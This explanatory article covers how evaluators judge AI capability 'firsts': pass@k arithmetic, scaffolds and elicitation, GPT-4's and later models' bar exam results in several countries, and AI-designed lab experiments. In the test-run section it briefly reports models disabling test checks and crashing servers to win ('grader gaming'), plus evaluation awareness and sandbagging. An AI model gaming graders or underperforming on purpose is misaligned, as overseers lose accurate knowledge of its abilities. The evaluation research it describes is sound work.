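# Recognising New Capabilities in Frontier AI Models: Thresholds, First Successes and the Effect of Scaffolding

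## What counts as a capability crossing, and how models are tested

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can write prose, computer code and instructions to other software. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test them constantly, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, to learn early whether a model could help someone break into a company's network or grow a dangerous virus. A new model usually scores somewhat better than the last one, but occasionally a model does something that none of its predecessors managed, such as passing a professional exam or finishing a simulated cyberattack. Testers then have to decide how much that first success means.

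A *capability crossing* is the first documented time a model does something that earlier models failed to do in comparable tests. This is a working description, not an established technical term, and evaluators tend to talk about milestones, thresholds or "firsts". The definition specifies "documented" because a model may have had the ability for months before anyone ran the right test or published the result. It specifies "comparable" because a new model often gets better tools and more computing time than its predecessor, which makes it hard to tell whether the model itself improved.

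### Once, reliably, officially

Accounts of AI progress often treat three different events as one: a model completes a task once, a model completes the task nearly every time, and an organisation, usually a company or a government institute, declares that the model has reached a threshold. These events need not happen together or in that order.

A model that sometimes succeeds at a task may still be far from doing it reliably. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models twenty attempts at each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with publicly available weights, solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% on all twenty attempts. Its average success rate was 52%. The number of tasks on which it has crossed a capability threshold therefore depends heavily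 on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. This choice also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by about nine percentage points in average success rate (66.5% against 57.4%), but by about thirty in the share of tasks solved on every attempt (47.5% against 17.6%).

A declared threshold is a different sort of event because it depends on a human decision. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which name certain dangerous capabilities and the protections each would require. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among the large developers, describes test scores as informing the decision but not determining it. Experts have to judge what a score means outside the test, and they may add a safety margin. A company can therefore introduce protections as a precaution before anyone has shown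 that the model has the dangerous capability. It can also see a striking success and conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the model is still some way from the threshold.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which evaluators call pass@k, is what remains:

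pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.1, the chance that all k = 10 attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Its pass@10, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds, is therefore about 65%. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is p^k, which for this model and ten attempts is one in ten billion.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | All 10 of 10 succeed |
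|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | practically never |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | practically never |
| 50% | 99.9% | practically certain | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically certain | practically certain | 35% |

So a "first" that consists of one success in a hundred attempts is about what one should expect from a model that fails 99 times in 100. The same model has only a 1% chance of succeeding on a single try, so success on a lone attempt is much better evidence of a high success rate. But if a hundred teams each try once and only the one that succeeds publishes, k is still 100, though the published result will show only one attempt.

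The older models that supposedly failed need the same scrutiny. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that zero observed successes do not establish a true success rate of zero. If two models each have a 10% success rate on a task and get ten attempts, the probability that the older one fails every time and the newer one succeeds at least once is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 23%. The tester then records a crossing that never happened. Over several dozen hard tasks, a tester should expect a few of these.

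Milletarì and Kundu also caution against putting the average success rate of a whole test into the formula, and an earlier result shows how large the error can be. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which brought pass@k into general use, tested Codex, an OpenAI model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had offered the same 28.8% chance, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. But the problems varied widely in difficulty. On three examples printed in the paper, the chance of a correct sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and at 0.005 even a hundred samples give only a 39% chance of success. The right procedure is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

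Because p isn't known in advance, Chen and colleagues made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the successes c, and calculated the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contained at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. For two successes in twenty attempts, it gives a pass@10 of 76%. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the simpler formula gives 65%, but that method is biased.

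Using pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems within a hundred samples. When the researchers used the model's own confidence to choose one sample, without running the tests, the chosen program worked for only 44.5%. This is less of a problem for code, since tests are easy to run. But ten laboratory protocols, only one of which would work, are much less useful to someone who cannot tell which one it is.

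### Inside a single test run

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can solve a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test in which the player exploits a flaw in a computer to retrieve a short hidden text, the flag. The tester will examine an agent, which is a model together with software that lets it act. Errors can occur at every stage of the test, and they can make the model look either more or less capable than it is.

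Some sources of error are present before a test run starts. The service hosting the model may run a compressed version of it or be misconfigured, and either can lower the score without any visible error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing a few early results with published scores to catch this. Safety training also lowers scores, because a model that refuses to attack a computer gets the same score as one that can't. Some developers keep versions with fewer refusals purely for testing. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the model's training data, can raise scores because the model may recall a solution instead of finding one. The usual safeguard is to keep test material secret, and the US National Institute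 of Standards and Technology (NIST) has set up a programme that tests models only on data it keeps sealed off.

The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a procedure for working in steps. It sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command on the test machine, returns the output to the model, and repeats the process with the next command. A poorly designed scaffold can hide an ability the model has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a gain of nearly ten percentage points on one set of cyber tasks from a better scaffold alone. A scaffold can also make a model look more capable than it is by giving it access to the answers. NIST found that some models with internet access looked up published walkthroughs of the exercises.

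*Elicitation* is the testers' effort to get a model's best performance. It includes work on prompts, scaffolds and tools, and can also include extra attempts, a larger computing budget or further training. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a test reports and the best score the same model could reach with more elicitation effort, and no tester can be sure of having closed it. Elicitation can also inflate the score, because a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model solves a particular set of tasks has partly fitted the prompt to those tasks. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends tuning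 on one set of tasks and reporting results on another.

The run ends when the agent finishes or uses up its budget. Testers usually set a *token budget*, a cap on the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write. In one comparison of cyber scaffolds, the AI Security Institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An agent that runs out two commands short of the flag scores zero. Extra attempts do not necessarily make up for a tight budget. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts attempts, k, separately from rounds of interaction with the environment, T. At T = 0 the model has to answer from memory, so retrying will not help if the task requires information that only the environment holds. A tester who allows a human hint during the run and does not report it credits the model with someone else's work.

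The last step is grading. Comparing a flag with the correct text is easy, but NIST found models that crashed the target server with a crude flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and models that disabled the checks in programming tests. It calls this "grader gaming" and separates it from "solution contamination", where the model gains access to the answer. A second language model often marks open-ended work and makes its own mistakes, so a sample needs checking against human markers. Graders can also be too strict. A check that requires one particular sequence of steps fails a model that found another valid route, so Li and colleagues examined only the final state of the records and, for some tasks, the closing message.

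A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past runs and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This offers some reassurance, but only about models up to 2025 and the reasoning they wrote down. Reading transcripts remains the best way to catch most of these faults, but it is slow and practice varies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) described consistent methods as "only beginning to emerge".

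### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a level of performance fixed in advance, such as the score a law graduate needs to pass a bar exam. Where no official pass mark exists, testers measure how well people do on the same task and use that *human baseline* as the threshold. An expert baseline can be lower than the word "expert" suggests. In the AI Security Institute's tests, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the open-ended biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones, so a model 60% above the biology baseline scores about 61%. The Frontier Model Forum lists choices that affect a baseline: who takes part, how much time they get, whether they may look things up and what they earn for doing well. Changing any of these may change the date at which a model crosses the threshold.

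Other thresholds are points on a continuous scale, such as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Setting the threshold at one hour or eight is a convention, and the trend on either side is usually more informative than the moment of crossing.

Testers can also build a task, such as a simulated company network that an agent has to break into from start to finish. It is easy to tell whether the agent has completed the task, so people argue instead about how realistic it is, for example whether anyone is defending the network.

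Finally, a capability threshold can be defined in words, as is usual in safety frameworks. For example, a developer might commit to act when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy a biological weapon. No test measures this directly, so someone must decide what "significantly" means and which measurable skills stand in for it. The Frontier Model Forum describes translating scores into real-world risk as one of the hardest parts of the work. Assessors often use expert-level performance as a dividing line. If a novice with the model's help still falls well short of it, they treat that as evidence that an obstacle remains. This inference assumes that people below expert level pose little danger.

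### Who keeps the record

Government institutes, independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR, and the developers themselves all record crossings. The UK AI Security Institute's first trends report, published on 18 December 2025, dates several of them and covers two years of testing on more than 30 models. Until then, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the results had gone mainly to government and AI companies, so the public record lagged behind.

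| When | First recorded by the UK institute |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Models score above biology PhDs on open-ended biology questions |
| Mid-2024 | A model outperforms experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments |
| Late 2024 | Models write feasible protocols for laboratory experiments |
| Mid-2025 | Models outperform experts at troubleshooting from images |
| 2025 | A model completes an expert-level cyber task |

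These entries rest on different kinds of evidence. The biology entries compare average scores with a human baseline, usually over ten attempts per task. The protocol entry relies on grading by a language model, backed by laboratory trials of selected protocols. For the cyber entry, a single solved expert-level task was enough. The AI Security Institute defines expert level as the work of people with at least ten years' experience, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release accompanying the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives "up to 10 years". The Institute does not name the models, and it places each one at its original release date even where it tested a later version, so an ability that arrived with an update can appear too early.

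The report also acknowledges that it may have underestimated what the models could do, since it often could not train them further, did not use the largest possible computing budgets and did not always build a scaffold for the task. Models may therefore have had capabilities in 2025 that it did not record. Its findings also go out of date quickly. In the report, models had low success rates beyond the first stage of a simulated network attack, but by spring 2026 the AI Security Institute was describing GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from end to end.

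## Bar exams: from one American test to several legal systems

Law graduates must pass a bar exam before they can practise. The exam is a convenient threshold for AI because an official body sets the pass mark and thousands of people take the same test every year. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed the Uniform Bar Exam, the most widely used American version, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Later scrutiny upheld the pass but not the top 10% ranking. Researchers in other countries have since tested AI models on their own bar exams, with much more mixed results.

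### How the Uniform Bar Exam works

The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which about forty American jurisdictions use. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024), which checks OpenAI's claim, describes the exam's three parts. The Multistate Bar Exam consists of 200 multiple-choice questions over six hours, and the Multistate Essay Exam consists of six essays over three hours. In the Multistate Performance Test, candidates have three hours to complete two practical tasks, such as drafting a memorandum, using only the materials provided.

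The exam is scored out of 400 points, with 200 for the multiple-choice part and 200 for the two written parts together. Examiners adjust the written scores to roughly match the average and spread of the multiple-choice scores, so a candidate's essay score depends partly on how well everyone else wrote.

Each state chooses its own pass mark, most commonly 270. Fast Company Middle East gives the range as 260 to 272, but Arizona's mark was 273 in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. A score of 265 is therefore enough to pass in some states but not others.

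### GPT-3.5 fails and GPT-4 passes

Around the turn of 2023, the legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito gave GPT-3.5 a full practice version of the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) cites their result that it answered 50.3% of the questions correctly. That is about twice the score expected from guessing among four options, but too low to pass. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes their forecast that a model might pass "within the next 0-18 months", and one did within about three months.

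*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito, Gao and Arredondo) reported that GPT-4 scored about 297 points, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. It answered about 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written answers. OpenAI reported a score of 298, with 158 points from multiple choice and 140 from the written parts.

Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* lists two of the four authors, Gao and Arredondo, as affiliated with Casetext, a legal software company. LawNext (2023) reported that Casetext had recently launched an assistant that runs on GPT-4. This commercial connection matters little for the multiple-choice score, which anyone with the answer key can check, but the essays needed human judgement. Lawyers among the authors marked them by comparing them with "representative good answers" that Maryland's bar examiners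 had published, then gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own.

### Top 10% of whom?

In its technical report, OpenAI explains how it calculated percentiles for most of the exams GPT-4 took, but gives no source for the bar exam percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. Martínez found only one other clue to the source, a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had looked up GPT-4's score on a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, very similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

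February is an unusual choice because most graduates first take the exam in July, and most February candidates failed the previous time. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the February 2019 chart is about 264, compared with about 282 in July. Using a July chart, Martínez found that GPT-4 dropped from about the 90th percentile to the 68th.

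Repeat candidates also make up about 23% of the July group nationally, and they score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part. Since nobody publishes the distribution of first-timers' total scores, Martínez estimated it. The estimate assumes a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean μ of 287.6, which is twice the published first-timer average on the multiple-choice part. The spread comes from New York's pass rate. If one knows what share of candidates fall below a pass mark x, a standard statistical table gives the number of standard deviations, z, between x and the mean. The standard deviation is then

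σ = (x − μ) / z

The resulting curve has a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, and GPT-4's score is higher than those of about 62% of first-timers.

Many of those first-timers failed and did not become lawyers on that attempt. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270. Suppose F(s) is the share of first-timers who score below s, and c is the pass mark. The share of successful candidates who score below s is then

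[F(s) − F(c)] / [1 − F(c)]

About 31% of first-timers score below 270 and 62% below 298, so the share of passing first-timers who score below GPT-4's 298 is (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 45%. This puts GPT-4 slightly below the middle of the group that passed. Martínez's abstract, however, gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure in the paper's table for a score of 300.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
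|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lower rows depend on assumptions, such as a bell curve and that anyone who scored below 135 on one half of the exam failed overall. But these assumptions would have to be badly wrong for the 90th percentile to hold, because the July chart alone lowers the figure by 22 points without any modelling. The best row to quote depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time candidates in general, and only those who passed when comparing the model with an actual lawyer. GPT-4 improved greatly on GPT-3.5 by any of these measures, since the older model was at about the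 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

### The essay score that nobody could verify

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test fifty times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Martínez could not confirm the written score of 140 in the same way, because the marking differed from that of a real bar exam. Official graders train for the job, work from a detailed guide to each question, and mark a common set of thirty essays until their scores agree. Katz and colleagues did not report doing any of this. Maryland publishes its good answers without their scores and describes them as neither average nor necessarily perfect, so it is hard to know what mark an equally good answer deserves.

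The independent lawyers were a useful check against favouritism, but they too apparently lacked the official guide, so they could not show whether everyone was marking too generously. The reported score of 140 also matches a straight conversion, since an average of 4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of 200 is 140. An actual state would first have adjusted the marks by comparing the essays with those of its own candidates.

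If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's written percentile would fall from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers and to below the 5th among those who passed. GPT-4 would have failed the whole exam only if the error were much bigger. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed 112 on the written parts to reach 270, and only about 4% of first-timers score lower than that. Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" for the model to have failed.

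Prompting had a similar effect. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when given worked examples and careful instructions. This raised it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-timers on that part, but even the lower result would have been enough to pass if the written score was anywhere near 140. Percentiles change quickly in this range because many candidates have similar scores, and ten more points on the total can mean overtaking a tenth of them. GPT-4 was also 28 points above the usual pass mark, which left a wide margin for error.

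### About forty states, but one exam

A candidate can take the Uniform Bar Exam once and use the score to apply for admission in many states. GPT-4's score would count as a pass in about forty jurisdictions, but all of these passes rest on the same answers and the same markers. If the markers were too generous, the error would affect every pass. Pass marks differ between jurisdictions, but this adds only that GPT-4's score was comfortably above all of them.

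An exam from another legal system is a separate test because the language and the law are different. In civil-law countries such as Japan, Brazil and Taiwan, the answer often depends on the exact wording of a statute. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Taiwan. A widowed father gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and his other son the same amount to open a shop, then dies leaving 3 million in cash. The examinee must work out how much the first son inherits.

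All 13 models tested got this wrong, and 11 of them split the cash equally. Taiwan's Civil Code treats money for starting a business as an advance on the inheritance, but not money for study. The estate therefore counts as 4.5 million and the first son receives 2.25 million. General legal reasoning does not help much if a model doesn't know that rule.

The evidence from different countries is still not fully independent, because the tests often use the same few models and several use AI to mark the answers.

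### Japan: the form of the question

Japan's bar exam has a multiple-choice part and a written part. A multiple-choice question may list three statements and ask the candidate to write 1 for each true one and 2 for each false one, so the answer is a string such as 211. In a group of three or more statements, a candidate loses two points for one mistake and all the points for two. To pass in 2024, candidates needed 93 points out of 175 and at least 40% in each of constitutional, civil and criminal law.

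*Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on the 2024 exam paper under these rules. Shin further trained some versions of the model on the 2019–2023 papers in their original format, and others on an existing set of 2,770 separate true-or-false statements from bar questions. Some versions also included a self-check, in which the model saw the question again with its answer and had to correct the answer only if it was clearly wrong. Each version took the exam three times.

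| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average score (pass mark 93) |
|---|---|
| No examples or extra training | 67.0 |
| Five examples, self-check | 76.3 |
| Trained on true-or-false statements | 64.0 |
| Trained on true-or-false statements, self-check | 80.7 |
| Trained on the original format | 92.3 |
| Trained on the original format, self-check | 94.7 |
| Four cooperating agents, trained on the original format | 75.7 |

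The best version scored between 94 and 96 and met the minimum in each subject. Without the self-check it scored between 91 and 93, so passing depended on a gain of about two points. Most of the improvement came from the training format. Training on true-or-false statements covered similar law but made the model worse at the actual exam. On one question with three statements, the model trained this way answered with four digits and scored nothing.

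Shin suggests that GPT-4.1 already had much of the necessary knowledge and that the training and self-check helped the model use it. This seems plausible given how little training material there was. But Shin instructed every version to print only the answer. GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before it replies, so this rule prevented it from working through the statements in writing. The score of 67 may therefore understate what the original model could do with a better prompt and no extra training.

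A score of 94.7 is also a narrow pass by human standards. Japan's Ministry of Justice (2026) reports in *令和８年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果*, its notice of the 2026 multiple-choice results, that the average score was 118.1 and the pass mark was 99. Of the 3,822 candidates whose papers it marked, 3,068 passed. The papers differ from year to year, but a typical candidate scores well above the pass mark.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) covers the written part, which Shin did not attempt. It tested three older models, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 questions from 2021 to 2023. Seven members of a university law faculty, each responsible for one subject, marked 189 answers. The average was 25.6 out of 100. In the real exam, a score below 25 means automatic failure. Claude 3 Opus did best, averaging 37.1 when given sample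 answers and the relevant statutes, but even that score falls in the lowest of the four official grade bands.

The sample answers mostly improved presentation. The markers complained much less often about bullet points and fragments, but still found that the models applied the law poorly to the facts of the case. Access to the statutes reduced the number of wrong or missing citations.

### Brazil: a pass on the written exam

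Brazil's bar exam also begins with multiple-choice questions. In the second phase, candidates choose one of seven areas of law, draft a legal document worth five points and answer four questions worth 1.25 each. They need six points out of ten. Between 20% and 45% of candidates pass each edition.

*Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) tested four models on the written papers in all seven areas from three editions held in 2024, 21 exams in total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all of them, with an average score of 7.93. GPT-4o passed 18, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 passed 16, and Qwen2.5-72B passed five.

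OpenAI's o1 marked the exams using the official model answers and points tables. To see whether it marked like a human, the researchers gave it three scripts by real candidates who had passed. It gave 9.8 to a script that human examiners had given 10, and matched their score of 8.15 on another. But it gave 7.5 to a script they had given 6.1, just above the pass mark. If o1 had been 1.4 points too generous on every exam, Claude would have passed 16 of the 21, and GPT-4o only nine. Three scripts are far too few to estimate the real error, and because all three had passed, the test did not show whether o1 would recognise a failing script. The researchers also did not apply the length limits that human candidates face.

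These scores look like a large advance on 2023, when legal specialists rated GPT-4's written answers to the Brazilian exam as poor. Part of the difference may come from using an AI marker instead of human ones. A clean comparison would need the same markers for both sets of answers.

Newer models score higher still. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) gives scores of 8.73 for GPT-5.2 and 9.05 for Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions. The two models' best scores were lower on a test built from exams for Brazilian judges, at 6.99 and 7.79.

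### Who marks the essays

Taiwan's results show a similar difference between the exams for lawyers and judges. Chen, Yeh and colleagues tested models on 117 essay questions from exams held between 2020 and 2024. The best models exceeded the threshold for lawyers, which about 11% of candidates meet, but not the one for judges and prosecutors, which 1–2% meet. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the essays using official scoring points. Both also took the test, so the researchers averaged their marks to limit any preference for their own answers.

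Human examiners in Poland judged AI models much less favourably. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the 2025 qualifying exam for the tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. Human applicants must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years' relevant experience. The models did satisfactorily on the fifty multiple-choice questions, but the official committee failed all of them on the written judgment, even though the researchers had built a system to retrieve relevant law for them. When AI models marked the same work, they often disagreed with the committee.

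| Exam and sitting | Best system or systems | Marker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, multiple choice, 2024 | GPT-4.1 with extra training and self-check | Answer key | 94.7 of 175; pass mark 93 |
| Japan, written, 2021–2023 | Claude 3 Opus with statutes | Law faculty | 37.1 of 100 |
| Brazil, written, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI | 7.93 of 10; pass mark 6 |
| Taiwan, written, 2020–2024 | Best of 13 models | AI | Above the lawyers' mark, below the judges' |
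| Poland, written judgment, 2025 | All three models | Official committee | Fail |

The models passed the written exams marked by AI and failed those marked by people. Lenient AI marking may be part of the reason, and the Polish result gives some support for this, but the exams also differed in difficulty and were taken by different models. The models' age alone does not explain the pattern, because o3 averaged about 30 on the Japanese essays and is newer than the Claude model that passed in Brazil. The best way to settle the question would be for official examiners to mark AI answers mixed in with those of real candidates, without knowing which were which. The failures in Japan and Poland involved models released by mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

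Two other results are consistent with this broad pattern but add little to it. Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, tested models on parts of the qualifying exam for European patent attorneys, and none reached the 90% accuracy they took as the professional standard. Amir (2026), in *AI Platforms Pass the Israeli Bar Exams with Flying Colors*, reports that ChatGPT and two legal AI tools scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions from Israel's June 2026 bar exam. Amir writes for Lizzy AI, which was testing the tools while developing its own legal database, and the company's summary gives no pass mark.

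### Fresh questions

Past bar exams are widely available online, often with sample answers, so contamination is a constant concern. The simplest protection is to use an exam held after a model's training data ends. The essay questions given to GPT-4 came from July 2022, while most of its training data ended in September 2021. The multiple-choice questions offer slightly less protection, because they were official questions already on sale to students. Japan's 2024 exam took place in July, a month after the training cut-off OpenAI gives for GPT-4.1.

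This protection lasts only until models are trained on more recent data. Pires and colleagues chose the 2024 Brazilian exams because they came after the known training cut-offs of the models they were testing. By the time Laitz and colleagues tested newer models on the same questions in 2026, the exams and their marking guides had been online long enough to have entered the training data. Better models probably account for a large part of the higher scores, but the test can no longer show how much.

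A cut-off also offers little protection if the model can search the web. Amir notes that ChatGPT may draw on blogs and other online publications for its answers, and these could include discussions of a recent exam. A new exam can also put a model at a disadvantage, because the law may have changed since the model was trained. Chen, Yeh and colleagues cite research in which models kept applying the old rules after Chinese criminal law was amended. Choi and colleagues dealt with the timing by telling each model to apply the law in force on the exam date.

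The NextGen bar exam, which is replacing the Uniform Bar Exam in the United States, had its first sitting in July 2026 in a small group of jurisdictions. It takes nine hours instead of twelve and puts more weight on practical skills, with sets of questions about a single client's problem. A model whose training ended before July 2026 cannot have seen the questions from that sitting, although it may have seen samples the examiners published earlier.

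The new exam also uses a different scoring scale, so NextGen scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 298. A first pass would count as crossing a capability threshold only if older models had failed the same questions. Testers would have to compare the models soon after the questions became available, before the next generation could train on them.

### What a pass says about legal work

Passing the Uniform Bar Exam shows that a model knows a good deal of general American law and can apply much of it to short, self-contained problems. This was new in 2023, and businesses had reason to notice. But Martínez points out that the exam does not cover any state's own law, and that its multiple-choice questions do not resemble lawyers' daily work. The essays are closer to that work, but GPT-4 did worse on them than on the multiple-choice questions.

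It is also possible to pass an exam while making errors that a client would not accept. GPT-4 passed comfortably despite getting about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Karp and colleagues say that legal work must be "always correct". No human lawyer meets that standard either, but it is hard to tell from an average score how serious the mistakes are or whether anyone would notice them.

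Some failures in practice have little to do with legal knowledge. For *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a document for the exam that lawyers take to file cases at India's Supreme Court. A certified examiner found the draft "not evaluable" because it broke so many of the court's rules on structure. The researchers blame the lack of document templates, which better software could provide.

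Wrong citations are harder to fix. Besides the exam questions, Chen, Yeh and colleagues tested models on 535 criminal judgments from Taiwan, covering 107 kinds of offence. The models were reasonably good at predicting the type of verdict and the sentence, but struggled to name the exact articles of law that applied. Lawyers need those articles to argue a case, and courts need them to justify a decision.

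Choi and colleagues found that 15% of the references to laws and 67% of the references to earlier court decisions in the Japanese essays were false. Supplying the relevant statutes lowered o3's overall rate of false references from 35% to 23%.

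## Designing laboratory experiments

Unlike a bar exam, which has set questions and a pass mark, laboratory research requires someone to choose the question, and the answer counts as a discovery only if it is correct and new. Since 2023, several teams have reported results from experiments that an AI model designed or helped to design, and OpenAI published four such projects between December 2025 and November 2026. Most of the debate about these experiments is over how much of the work the model did and how new the results were.

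Experimental work has six steps. For example, a chemist chooses a reaction whose yield is worth improving (the problem), guesses that a certain additive will help (the hypothesis), and decides which amounts, temperatures and controls to compare (the design). Someone then mixes, heats and measures the samples (the run). The chemist judges whether the differences are larger than the measurement noise (the interpretation) and decides whether to drop the additive or test it further (the next step).

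Software could do several of these steps long before language models existed. A Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next set of quantities to try, but a human first has to list the ingredients and say what to maximise. A language model that only adjusts quantities on a given list is doing what older software could already do. It is more interesting if the model proposes an ingredient that wasn't on the list, or picks the problem.

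### Two systems from 2023

Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early attempt to let a language model direct chemistry. *AutoLabs* (2025), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes how it worked. A human supplied a synthesis goal, which a planner based on GPT-4 broke into smaller tasks. The planner looked up the equipment's documentation, then sent commands to liquid handlers (robots that dispense measured volumes) and cloud laboratories (automated labs that customers operate remotely).

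The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, bakes mixtures of powders in furnaces and scans the products with X-rays to find out what has formed. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a 2023 paper in *Nature* credited the lab with making dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed.

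Both objections were about the interpretation of the results, not the robots. A lab can mix, heat and scan its samples perfectly and still report a known compound as a new one if it misinterprets the data. The A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but speed does not prevent this kind of error. Its staff still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. At night, a graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams or a sample spills.

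### Better reasoning or a better scaffold?

AutoLabs turns a request in ordinary English into instructions for a liquid handler. The user describes the experiment, and the system has to work out the quantities, the layout of the vials and the order of the steps, but it does not look for discoveries. Its developers built many versions, which makes it useful for separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

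In the full version, a supervisor agent talks to the user and passes work to five others. One clarifies the request, one calculates amounts of chemicals, one arranges the vials, one plans the heating and stirring, and one writes out the final steps. Another agent then checks the result and can revise it up to five times. The researchers compared 20 configurations that differed in the model's reasoning ability, the number of agents, the calculation tools and the self-checks. To vary reasoning ability, they used either GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, or o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through problems step by step.

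The five test tasks ranged from eight calibration samples of one chemical in methanol to a study of four reactions at six different times, with transfers between two plates of vials. The researchers wrote the correct procedure for each task by hand and compared the system's version with it. They measured errors in the chemical amounts by a normalised root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. For the steps, they used the F1 score. If P is the share of the system's steps that belonged in the procedure, and R is the share of the required steps that it included, then

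F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In *AutoLabs*, reasoning ability mattered most, reducing the error in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. *AutoLabs* reached an F1 score of 0.89 on difficult syntheses when it combined strong reasoning, several agents and repeated self-checks, so the score doesn't isolate how much using several agents helped. If wrong and missing steps were about equally common, a score of 0.89 also means that roughly one step in nine was wrong or missing, which could easily ruin an experiment.

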